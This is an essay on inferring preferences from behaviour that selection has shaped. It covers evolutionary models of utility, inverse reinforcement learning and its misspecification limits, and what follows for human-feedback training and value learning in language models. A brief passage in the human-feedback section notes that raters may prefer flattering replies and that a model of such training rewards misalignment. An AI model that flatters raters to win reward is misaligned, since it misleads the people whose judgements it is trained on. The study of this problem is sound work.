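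An invented example shows why one fixed pleasure may not be enough. Suppose a forager underestimates the risk of famine and so undervalues eating a steak by 5 percentage points of survival. A pleasure in eating worth 5 points would correct this. But he judges the dangers of hunting more accurately and undervalues a hunt by only 1 point, so with the same pleasure he would go on hunts that lowered his chances of survival by up to 4 points. If he instead felt a pleasure in eating worth 1 point and a displeasure worth 4 points at leaving a visible steak uneaten, he would make the right decision in both situations.

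An observer would find that this man values steak five times as much at the table as on the hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why cashews are hard to resist in a bowl but easy to leave in the pantry. In their model, the inner conflict is not an evolutionary mistake and does not require a mismatch between ancient and modern conditions.

Happiness can also depend on what a person is used to. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, assume that happiness has upper and lower limits and that people can't distinguish options whose expected happiness is nearly the same. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a gatherer can't detect differences below 0.05. One route yields an average of 50 fruits and another 47, both with a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100, the routes would differ by only 0.03, too little for her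 to detect. If it jumped from 0 to 1 at 50 fruits, the better route would give an expected happiness of 0.50 and the other 0.38, a difference she could detect.

Rayo and Becker find that the best happiness function has such a jump at the harvest a person could expect if she chose well. The jump moves as she learns from her own past harvests and her neighbours', so fifty fruits may delight her after a bad year and disappoint her after a good one. She prefers more fruit to less in both cases, so an observer would be wrong to infer from her disappointment that she no longer cared about fruit.

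Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that selection may have favoured this gap between expected and actual enjoyment. An observer could therefore predict a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what will make that person happy.

In *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, Price and Jones add that nobody can learn from fitness directly, because it plays out over more than a lifetime. People can learn from hunger, security or love for their children, which give feedback sooner. Price and Jones describe herders in northern Kenya who keep camels as well as goats, although goat herds grow three times as fast. A household with a mixed herd, mostly of camels, has nearly a 70% chance of persisting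 in the long term, compared with 0.4% for one with only goats. An observer who counted only average growth would have to conclude that the herders are especially fond of camels, when they may simply want their households to survive.

### Rewards that evolve in a simulation

These models identify the wants that would best serve fitness, but selection may not always produce them. Robson and Robalino also distinguish utility that only describes choices from "substantive" utility, the brain activity that drives them. Substantive utility is hard to measure in animals, but a researcher can read it directly in a simulation.

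In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated prey and predators that inherit what they find rewarding but not how to behave. Each prey animal is born with four numbers that set how rewarding or unpleasant it finds eating, moving, seeing other prey and seeing predators. It then learns from scratch how to get as much reward as it can. Animals that gather enough energy tend to reproduce, and their young inherit the four numbers with small random changes.

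Over roughly 500 generations of prey, eating became rewarding in all five runs. Prey often evolved something like fear, finding the sight of a predator unpleasant, but in two runs most prey came to find it rewarding. They also found other prey strongly rewarding, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made it less necessary for individuals to avoid predators. In another run, a lineage that formed larger groups lived alongside a more solitary one that turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other.

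Some prey liked the sight of predators, although an observer who knew only that selection favoured prey that survived might have assumed that they all feared predators. In a separate test with stationary pits and no predators, no fear of the pits evolved, even though falling into one drained as much energy as ten items of food supplied.

The simulation shows that the same pressure to survive and reproduce can lead to opposite wants. It does not rule out that selection could produce a direct wish for offspring, because reproduction was not among the things the animals could find rewarding.

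### Three outcomes and how to test for them

As in the squirrel example, an individual may want the outcome its behaviour was selected to produce, or it may have only a habit or bias. It may also have a proxy motive, which means it wants something that used to accompany that outcome. Each possibility calls for a different test.

| What selection produced | Example | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
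| Matching motive | A parent's love | Reflection on why the trait evolved | The parent still wants the child to thrive |
| Habit or bias | Guessing tails on a fifth of the tosses of a coin that favours heads | Feedback on what the habit costs | The person stops and is glad to have done so |
| Proxy motive | A gosling that follows a person | New conditions that separate the object from the function | The gosling keeps following the person |

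In Mayr's example, a newly hatched goose accepts the first moving object it can follow as its parent. In the wild this is nearly always its mother, so following keeps it safe. If the first moving object is a person, the gosling becomes attached to that person. Young cowbirds grow up in other species' nests but seek out other cowbirds as soon as they are independent, even though they have never seen one. Both species stay with their own kind in ordinary conditions, so only unusual conditions reveal what each responds to.

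Whether a motive matches its function depends on how broadly one describes the function. Parental love matches its function if that function is to keep a child alive. If the function is to spread copies of genes, love is a proxy motive, since adoptive parents love children who are genetically unrelated to them. The narrower description is more useful for inferring what a parent wants, because it identifies what the parent will try to protect.

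For people, reflection is the most direct test of what they want, but it can give the wrong answer. Someone who puts the cashews in the pantry may say he would rather not want them, but he still wants them when the bowl is in front of him. He also wants to be free of the temptation. Some philosophers argue that learning that a value evolved may give a person a reason to doubt it, but people can doubt a value and still hold it.

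Feedback can also fail to change behaviour that serves nothing the person wants. Robson describes a 1997 experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains with occasional moderate losses, and made money on average. The other two gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, and lost money on average. Healthy people began to favour the profitable decks before they could explain why. People with damage to a particular part of the frontal lobes kept drawing from the losing decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. They seem to have lacked the emotional response that would have led them to act on this knowledge, but an observer might have concluded that they loved risk.

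Behaviour in new conditions can also have more than one explanation. People often cooperate in anonymous, one-off games in which nobody can reward them for it. Sterelny reports that the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles see this as evidence that people care about fairness and the welfare of others. Their critics reply that the players are following habits that benefit them in ordinary life, where people meet again and remember. Feedback could help distinguish these explanations. Repeated proof that nobody would learn of their choices should make players more selfish if they were only following a habit, but should make little difference if they cared about the other player.

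An observer cannot ask an animal to reflect, so they have to rely on how it responds to feedback and new conditions. Even then, a gosling that follows a person might be doing so by reflex, not because it wants to reach them. If it searched for a way around a fence placed in its path, that would be better evidence that it wanted to.

### Are values ultimately about descendants?

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that selection favours beliefs and values that together make a creature act roughly as if its beliefs were accurate and it wanted more descendants than its rivals. He accepts that people now have a "big mess of opaque habits and desires" instead of that simple wish. But he predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly that they value having more descendants, because a simple, abstract goal is easier to apply in varied and changing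 conditions. He expects this of both biological and artificial descendants, and also if whole communities reproduce as units. He sees no way to avoid it except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would require a strong government over all of civilisation.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people's many desires are their values, and that none of them is a desire for fitness. Brains learned from rewards long before any could reason about distant consequences. They were rewarded for things such as sweet food and sex, which followed actions soon enough to learn from and had usually led to reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these rewards. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and people who learn about it do not usually adopt it as a goal.

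Contraception is the clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. In ancestral conditions, sex and reproduction went together, so an observer could hardly have told a desire for one from a desire for the other. Contraception separated them, and many people chose sex without reproduction. Birth rates also fell as incomes rose, which Rayo and Robson take as further evidence that people will trade offspring for other things. Parents could in principle be having fewer children so that each does better, but this would serve fitness only if smaller families ended up with more descendants.

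Hanson's argument allows for this, because he claims only that the two sets of values produce similar behaviour in the environments where selection took place. Yudkowsky concedes that a billion more years of selection might produce creatures that deliberately maximise fitness. They disagree more about what will come next, and whether to welcome it, than about what people want now.

The economists' models give Hanson's prediction some support. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an individual who fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, since pleasure in food or sex is useful only because it corrects for ignorance. As people learn more about what affects reproduction, they have less need for these other wants. But the prediction also requires that a direct wish for descendants be heritable and that selection consistently favour it for long enough.

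Even if Hanson is right about the future, his argument does not show that people alive today have a hidden wish. He says that someone may be content to pursue their present values, as long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. A couple who use contraception because they don't want children may leave no descendants to share their outlook. An observer who concluded that they really wanted descendants, and tried to help them have some, would be working against their deliberate choice.

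## What reward inference recovers from such behaviour

Contraception let observers distinguish a desire for sex from a desire for offspring, because it separated sex from reproduction. A program that infers wants from behaviour usually has only a record of choices made under fairly constant conditions, which seldom includes such a separation. If selection shaped those choices to benefit something other than the chooser, the program can infer the wrong wants even when it fits the record perfectly.

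### From choices to a reward

Before a program can search for the reward function that makes a record of choices most probable, an engineer has to pick a behaviour model. A very common one is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × value of *a*)

Here P(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and β measures how reliably it picks better options. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two options, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in their values.

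Suppose 100 animals choose nest sites under shared weather, and 80 of them nest in the valley. The engineer assumes that each animal wants offspring of its own. A valley nest yields 2.4 offspring on average and a plateau nest 0.6, a difference of 1.8. These choices are most probable under the model when its odds of a valley nest match the observed 4 to 1. This requires β × 1.8 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so β is about 0.77. The model would predict 67 valley nests with half that β and 94 with twice that β.

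The record determines only the product of β and the reward gap. Animals that cared twice as much about offspring but chose half as reliably would leave the same record. The record also contains no evidence against the assumption that the animals want their own offspring and make mistakes. Several other descriptions fit an 80/20 split, but the program can't compare them because the engineer gave it only this one.

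### Tripling the stakes

Suppose food becomes plentiful and every successful nest yields 9 offspring instead of 3. The gap triples to 5.4, so β times the gap rises to 4.16 and the odds rise from 4:1 to 64:1. The fitted model now predicts that 98.5% of the animals will nest in the valley. But animals that inherited an 80/20 rule from a lineage that needed it will still nest there 80% of the time. The engineer will expect one or two of the next 100 nests to be on the plateau, when about 20 will be.

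On the old record, the model predicted 80 valley nests and there were 80. No model that gives every animal the same odds could have fitted better, so checking the fit more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

Refitting the model to the new record alone cuts β to a third of its old value, so the animals seem to have become three times as careless just when the stakes tripled. With one β fitted to both records, each of 100 nests, the model incorrectly predicts 64% in the valley at the old stakes and 85% at the new ones.

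The engineer could do better by considering more than one explanation from the start. Ramachandran and Amir showed how to combine prior knowledge with observed actions to get a probability for each possible reward function, and the engineer can do the same for behaviour models. Suppose she assigns 95% probability to the noisy maximiser with β = 0.77 and 5% to an inherited coin that picks the valley 80% of the time. A thousand nests at the old stakes would leave these probabilities unchanged, because both explanations predict 80%. Ten nests at the new stakes, two of them on the plateau, would raise the coin's probability from 5% to 63%.

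### Whose reward does a bee maximise?

Studying animal behaviour was one of the original uses proposed for reward inference. Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to LessWrong, he did so partly because the reward functions of humans and animals can't be observed directly. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which he wrote with Andrew Ng, was the first formal treatment and lists "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system" among the method's uses. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging as an example and refer readers to that paper's introduction.

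A foraging bee is an awkward example because she seldom has young of her own and takes most of her nectar home. In *Why are bumble bees risk-sensitive foragers?*, Cartar and Dill (1990) tested whether the colony's needs affect her choices. They let nine workers from four colonies choose between two patches of 21 artificial flowers. For most of the bees, every flower in the constant patch held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while about half the flowers in the variable patch held 1 microlitre and the rest held 5. Before each set of trips, Cartar and Dill either drained the colony's honey pots or added sugar solution to them.

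The bees went to the variable patch first on 30.6% of trips after the researchers had added to the pots, and on 56.7% after they had drained the pots. Eight of the nine bees went there first more often after the draining, and the ninth did not change. The foragers themselves were in no danger of starving, since a few flowers gave them all the energy they needed.

An engineer who left the honey pots out of the record would see bees choosing the variable patch 43.6% of the time and conclude that they hardly cared about variability. With the pots included, the engineer would see that bees avoid variable flowers when the colony is well stocked and are drawn to them when stores are low. The sample was small and the bees differed a good deal, but the result is hard to explain if each bee cared only about feeding herself.

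The reward function can describe the individual bee rather than the colony, with the state of the pots as one influence on her choices. The colony's need may explain why selection favoured the shift, but a single bee makes the choice, and Cartar and Dill gave the bees three hours to inspect the pots first. An experimenter could test this by hiding a large store of honey where the colony could use it but the forager would not find it. If she still responded to the empty pots, their state would predict her choices better than the colony's real reserves.

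The inferred reward also depends on how the engineer thinks bees calculate rates of energy gain. Cartar and Dill chose nectar volumes that made the two patches equal when the rate is calculated for each flower and then averaged, which is how earlier experiments suggested bees judge flowers. The standard method divides total energy by total time, and on Cartar and Dill's figures it makes the variable patch about 16% better. An engineer who used it would therefore infer that a bee with no preference between the patches disliked risk.

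Biologists have had similar difficulty identifying the quantity that bees maximise. Many assumed it was the net rate of energy gain, which is energy gained minus energy spent, divided by time. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, reanalysed four studies that seemed to support this and found that efficiency, the ratio of energy gained to energy spent, fitted about as well. In one of the studies, bees worked their way up foxglove stems, where the higher flowers held less nectar. Bees should have left after the fourth flower if they maximised net rate and after the fifth if they maximised efficiency, but on average they left after 4.55 flowers.

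Charlton and Houston suggested distinguishing efficiency from net rate by changing how much energy the food contains. Halving the energy in all nectar halves the efficiency of every option, so their ranking by efficiency stays the same. But it can change their ranking by net rate, because the gain shrinks while the cost of flying stays the same.

Later experiments did find differences. In *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, some bees kept visiting vertical flowers even though horizontal ones would have been more efficient. This fitted a preference for a high rate of energy return. According to *Honeybee economics*, honeybees maximise their rate of intake when they can, but maximise efficiency instead when the flow of food is limited.

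A solitary bee that fed only her own young and a worker that fed her sisters could make identical choices among flowers, so a program would infer the same reward function for both from those choices. To find out who benefits, a researcher would have to track the nectar back to the nest and see who eats it.

### Any reward can fit

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation but not how rational it is. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns the agent's reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless.

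Three such pairs would fit the nesting animals however long the record was:

- They want nothing and simply act as they do.
- They want to perform exactly the acts they perform, and they do so perfectly.
- They want to avoid those acts, and they always do the opposite of what they want.

More generally, reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. An assistant that acted on the wrong pair could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

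A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and found that the absurd pairs are among the simplest. A program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that the agent wants nothing. A sensible account has to add much more, such as the size of each of the agent's biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the fact that this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

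Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd pairs are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but argued only informally that sensible accounts are complex. Even without the informal argument, observers cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent's wants from their exact opposites, because reversing a pair adds almost nothing to its length. Observers therefore need assumptions that they cannot get from behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

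An engineer could try to get the missing assumptions from evolution by treating apparent mistakes as good solutions to ancestral problems and then working out which goals they served. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this idea but object that it requires human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". An engineer who applied it to the nests would interpret the 80/20 split as perfect pursuit of lineage growth and attribute that goal to every animal in place of its own.

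### Which wrong models do harm

Engineers who use reward inference rely on a model of behaviour that is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model matter, assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to identify the same best behaviour as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order as the true reward does.

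| Assumed behaviour model | Same best behaviour | Same ranking of all behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | Fails if the model is wrong in any way | Fails even if the model is right |
| Softmax | Holds if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Holds if only β is wrong |

Whether the nesting animals meet the weaker standard depends on the payoffs. When success in sun and success in rain are worth the same, they nest most often in the valley, and the softmax model correctly identifies it as the best site for an individual. If a successful nest instead yields 3 offspring in sun and 15 in rain, the plateau yields 3 on average (0.2 × 15) and the valley still yields 2.4. An animal that wanted the most offspring would then nest on the plateau, but the growth-optimal share in the valley remains 80%, because a wrong choice still yields nothing.

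If the engineer kept the old β of 0.77, the program's estimate would be that an offspring raised in rain was worth only a fifth as much to the animal as one raised in sun. If she instead assumed that all offspring counted equally, β would come out at about −2.3, which describes an animal that prefers to have fewer offspring. Ordinary data and a standard method therefore produce a mild version of the reversed pair.

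The program fails the stronger standard even when it identifies the best site. Suppose there are three kinds of weather with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, each suiting a different site, and the animals choose each site as often as its weather occurs. The sites' average yields are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so the middle site is 40% of the way from the worst to the best. The softmax model takes its values from the logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which puts the middle site 61% of the way up. An assistant using these values would choose the middle site over an even chance of the best or the worst, although the even chance would give the animal more offspring on average.

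Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the pass-or-fail standards with a measure of distance and found that a very slightly wrong model can lead to a very large error in the reward. The softmax rule suggests how, since β times the gap is 4.6 if an agent takes the worse of two actions 1% of the time and 9.2 if it does so 0.01% of the time. This difference of less than one percentage point doubles the inferred strength of preference, so even a rare inherited habit can have a large effect on the inferred reward.

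The program can also be wrong about how patient a person is. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that if the program uses the wrong discount rate, none of the standard models guarantees that it will correctly identify the best behaviour. Shared catastrophes could have led selection to produce people who discount the future by 5.5% a year when their own mortality would justify only 3%. Such a person would choose $65 now over $100 in ten years, because the later payment is worth about $59 to them today. A program that assumed 3% would calculate that the later payment is worth $74, so to explain the choice it would have to give the person an extra liking for immediate money that they don't actually have.

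The errors that these theorems show are possible may be worse than those that usually occur. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. A more accurate model is therefore worth having even if it is imperfect.

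### Learning how wants become behaviour

The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) learns the connection between wants and behaviour from examples in which the reward is already known. One network summarises an agent's behaviour, and another uses that summary to predict how rewarding a given situation is for the agent. The behaviour can be clumsy, mistaken or just a gesture towards the goal. With enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour, provided that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. It performed almost perfectly on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour, and on robot tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

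If the training examples included animals that matched 80/20 at both the old and the tripled stakes, the method would learn that an 80/20 split does not indicate the stakes. For a new group of matchers, it would predict the average gap in the training data, which would be 3.6 if the two cases were equally common. That prediction would be wrong at either level of stakes, but the method would no longer treat a fixed habit as a measure of how much the animals cared.

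The method depends on the rewards that the engineer enters as known. If she entered numbers of offspring, the method would learn to predict numbers of offspring, whatever the animals wanted. Likewise, an experimenter may enter a dollar for each correct guess as a participant's reward, but a bored participant may also want variety. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee concerns the rewards in the data, so it cannot show that participants want those rewards.

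*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent already knows what is good for it. Its example is someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they prefer thrillers. The paper studies two kinds of learner. The first makes mistakes, but its average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn which action is best for such a learner but not how much better it is, because the learner would end up choosing thrillers whether it liked them slightly more than comedies or a hundred times more.

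The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of each action's value that improve over time. An observer who knows β and fixes the sum of the values can recover the sizes of the rewards from the learner's long-run choice frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for single repeated choices and for sequences in which actions change the situation. They left open whether an observer can also closely match the learner's choice probabilities at every stage.

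If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and a person keeps guessing heads at that rate indefinitely, she is neither kind of learner, because her loss from wrong guesses does not shrink. A program that treated her as a softmax learner would infer the same ln 4 from her frequencies and make the same mistake when the stakes changed. A longer record would distinguish her from a slow learner who happened to be at 80%, even at constant stakes, because the slow learner's share of heads guesses would keep rising.

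Foragers in changing conditions are harder to classify. Niv, Joel and colleagues evolved learning rules for simulated bumblebees that had to respond quickly when the rewards from flowers changed, and these rules produced both matching and risk aversion. A bee that never stops exploring may therefore match because selection favoured a good way of learning, rather than because of shared risk.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that a reward function inferred in one environment will predict the wrong behaviour in another. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can solve this problem. The paper's program first requests demonstrations in every available environment, then more where they would add the most information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than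 other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features the engineer has listed. The possible error grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of that optimality, and this shortfall may be large for agents that follow an inherited rule in the wrong conditions.

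### Finding out that the benefit lies elsewhere

None of these methods can establish by itself that a behaviour maximises something at a level other than the individual. They can show that self-interest fits the behaviour badly, as tripling the stakes did, but the explanation they infer for the poor fit depends on which explanations the engineer included. If all her features concern the animal's own offspring, no combination of them will represent the growth of its lineage.

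Villin and colleagues' program would also miss one of the most useful experiments, which is to give every nest its own weather. The program searches for environments that differ in what happens after each action. Giving each nest separate weather doesn't change any individual animal's odds, so if the engineer described the environment from one animal's point of view, the program would detect no difference and would not request the data.

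An engineer who suspects shared risk therefore has to choose the experiments herself. The table shows the share of animals that would nest in the valley under four explanations, all of which give 80% in the original conditions.

| How the animals choose | Every yield triples | Every nest gets 3 extra offspring | Each nest gets its own weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, for their own offspring | 98.5% | 80% | 80% |
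| In proportion to each site's average yield | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| By an inherited 80/20 coin | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| By a flexible rule for lineage growth | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows why changing the stakes alone is not a reliable test. Animals that chose in proportion to yield would be responding only to their own prospects, yet they would still choose the valley 80% of the time when yields tripled. Adding 3 offspring to every nest, whatever the weather, would distinguish them from animals with a flexible rule for lineage growth. The valley would then yield 5.4 on average and the plateau 3.6, so animals choosing in proportion to yield would move towards an even split. Animals with the flexible rule would all choose the valley, because a wrong choice would now yield half as much as a right one.

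If the last row fitted, the engineer would have good evidence that the animals' choices follow lineage growth, but not that the animals want it, because a wish to outdo the average would produce the same results. If the inherited coin fitted, no experiment on these animals could show why they had it. The engineer would need to compare populations with different histories to learn what selection favoured. If shared risk explains the coin, animals whose ancestors had sun in 90% of generations should nest in the valley about 90% of the time, and animals whose ancestors each faced their own weather should always nest there.

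To interpret costly signals, an engineer needs a record of who was watching. Suppose a man shares his food 80% of the time when others can see him and 20% of the time when they cannot. If half the observations come from each condition and the engineer leaves out the audience, the man seems indifferent to sharing. With the audience included, the softmax model gives sharing a value of +1.39 when others are watching and −1.39 when they are not, in units of 1/β. An audience therefore adds 2.77 to the value he places on sharing, which is twice the size of his dislike of sharing unseen. This assumes that he chooses equally carefully in both conditions and that, when nobody can see him, he believes this is so.

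## Correcting preference learning, and how much correction is needed

When a man shares his food, an engineer can correct the inference about his preferences by recording who was watching. Most AI systems learn from other human data, such as purchases, survey answers and ratings of chatbots' replies, and selection distorts some of these much more than others.

### Which human data are exposed

Behavioural data need the most correction when they record choices that are rare and dangerous, affect relatives, or are made in front of others. People decide only a few times in their lives whether to emigrate, enlist or have a child, and selection may have shaped those decisions to benefit a lineage, a family or a reputation. Grocery purchases need less correction. A shopper makes thousands of small choices, in which bet-hedging has little advantage. If she keeps buying sugar, she probably likes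 it, regardless of why her ancestors evolved to like it.

Stated preferences avoid part of the problem, because when a person says she would rather stay at home, an observer doesn't have to infer that from her movements. But people may also adjust their answers for whoever will read them, and they may not know what they want. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, compared what people say about risk with what they choose. In one experiment, 254 people answered 30 survey questions about how likely they would be to do things such as take a skydiving class. They also chose between small lotteries and sure payments, and described two dilemmas from their own lives. Two language models replied to each dilemma, one usually more boldly than the other, and the participants rated the replies.

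The survey scores predicted who would prefer the bolder model's advice, but the lottery choices did not, even though only the lotteries had money at stake. This supports asking people about their preferences, with two reservations. The lotteries paid at most $10, which may reveal little about how someone approaches a career change, and rating a reply is more like answering a survey than taking a risk.

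Engineers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater picks the better of two replies, a program fits a reward function to many such choices with the two-option softmax rule, and further training makes high-reward replies more likely. Raters risk nothing and make many choices, so bet-hedging should hardly affect their judgements. Evolved tastes could still affect them, for example if raters prefer replies that flatter them or take their side.

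How many raters share a taste matters more than how strong it is in any one of them. If each rater independently picks the worse reply 30% of the time, a majority of a hundred raters will almost always favour the better one. But if selection gave all of them the same weakness for flattery, adding a thousand more raters would not help. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) analyses a simple game model of this kind of training and finds that it leads to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions but rewards misalignment when the human judge's choices are biased. The model does not measure how biased real raters are.

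### Do language models take on human attitudes to risk?

Language models first learn to predict human text, and engineers then train them to be useful assistants. Human attitudes to risk could enter at either stage. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on risky decisions in a range of scenarios and then on a purely mathematical version. It reports that the models' choices resembled those described by prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Its hypothesis is that the models acquired this bias along with human language.

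Some models also have fairly stable attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on three tasks, including steering a drone through uncertain winds and investing in a simulated market. Fish and colleagues gave 54 models the same kinds of questions they gave people, and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. As a group, these models were slightly more cautious than people and varied less. A model's answers to questions about risks such as skydiving predicted how bold its advice would be.

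Other evidence suggests that the later training removes some human patterns. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the individual responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Models that had only had the initial training on text predicted people better than the assistants made from them. In Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the gap was 0.02 standard deviations in an early generation and 0.16 in a recent one. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found the same for 10,050 human decisions in repeated games such as bargaining, where the models without later training beat the assistants in 9.7 comparisons for each one they lost.

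These findings are compatible, because a model can be about as cautious as the average person and still predict a particular person's choices poorly. The effect of later training seems to depend on its type. According to *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), models trained to follow instructions made choices that fit standard utility functions, while the choices of text-only models and models trained on human feedback fit none of the functions tested.

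Being more human-like does not always make a model a better adviser. A model that learned from people's guesses about a coin biased towards heads might recommend tails on a fifth of the tosses, and a user who wanted to win would do better if later training removed that habit. But the same training might also remove a caution that a parent with little money really wants an adviser to share.

### Learning the want or its usual companion

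*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models infer from choices that have two possible explanations. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who, for example, always prefers an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally. If it picks the tool that avoids harm, it has generalised from the value rather than the style.

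Nine models did this in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The figure measures a tendency more than an error, because the user's past choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that this perfect overlap is a worst case and that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They also tested only models from 2024 and 2025, which are far weaker than today's. But the models identified the right option when told which values the choices expressed, so their difficulty seems to be inferring unstated values.

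A system that always favoured the more fundamental explanation would also make mistakes. It might repeat the borrowed-goal error by concluding that a couple who use contraception really want children. In the benchmark, deep values are what people want to want on reflection, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. By that definition, having descendants is not a deep value for this couple, however strongly selection favoured it.

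### A bias to remove or a value to keep?

Suppose a woman refuses a coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100. If losing a dollar matters twice as much to her as gaining one, the flip is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −$25 to her, even though it would earn her $25 on average. An assistant that manages her money has to decide whether to make such bets for her.

If the designer treats loss aversion as a bias, the assistant should accept. Over 100 flips, she would gain $2,500 on average and have less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. If each loss really hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her, the same 100 flips would, on average, leave her worse off by the equivalent of $2,500. How often she hears the results may also matter. If she saw only the yearly total, she would almost always see a gain, so the assistant could ask whether she would like that.

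Some engineers build loss aversion into training. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes "human-aware losses", which treat a desirable reply as a gain and an undesirable one as a loss, in line with prospect theory. These methods match or outperform the usual ones. This suggests that prospect theory is a useful guide to how people react to replies, but users might not want an assistant to be loss-averse with their money.

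An evolutionary explanation would help the designer but wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose loss aversion evolved because losing a day's food could kill a hungry person, while gaining a day's food brought only a little comfort. It would then have served the individual, and it would still suit someone with no savings. The designer would have reason to question it in a rich investor, though the investor might still hate losing.

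### What should the system aim at?

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations that determine which outcomes people prefer. Some of these adaptations serve a person and their kin, and others, such as a sense of fairness, help people live together. The definition gives AI systems a scientific question to research and a theory of when human wants will misfire, mostly when conditions differ from those in which the wants evolved. It also avoids attributing to people the goal of spreading their genes, which is not among Dearnaley's examples of human values. Those examples include flowers, honesty and temperatures of about 75°F.

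A commenter objected that human values conflict and include ambition and dominance, and that deriving them from evolutionary psychology would favour one's own tribe over humanity. Dearnaley replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. The essay also argues that in a world where everyone trades with everyone, fairness extends to all people.

A more basic difficulty is that not every adaptation is a preference. If people inherited a tendency to choose at random that led them to choose badly one time in five, the designer could exclude it from the definition of preferences only by already knowing that it was a habit. Dearnaley also admits that evolution does not settle what to do about wants that now harm people, such as the love of sugar and fat. For serious cases, the essay appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, so it relies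 on reflection where a designer most needs guidance.

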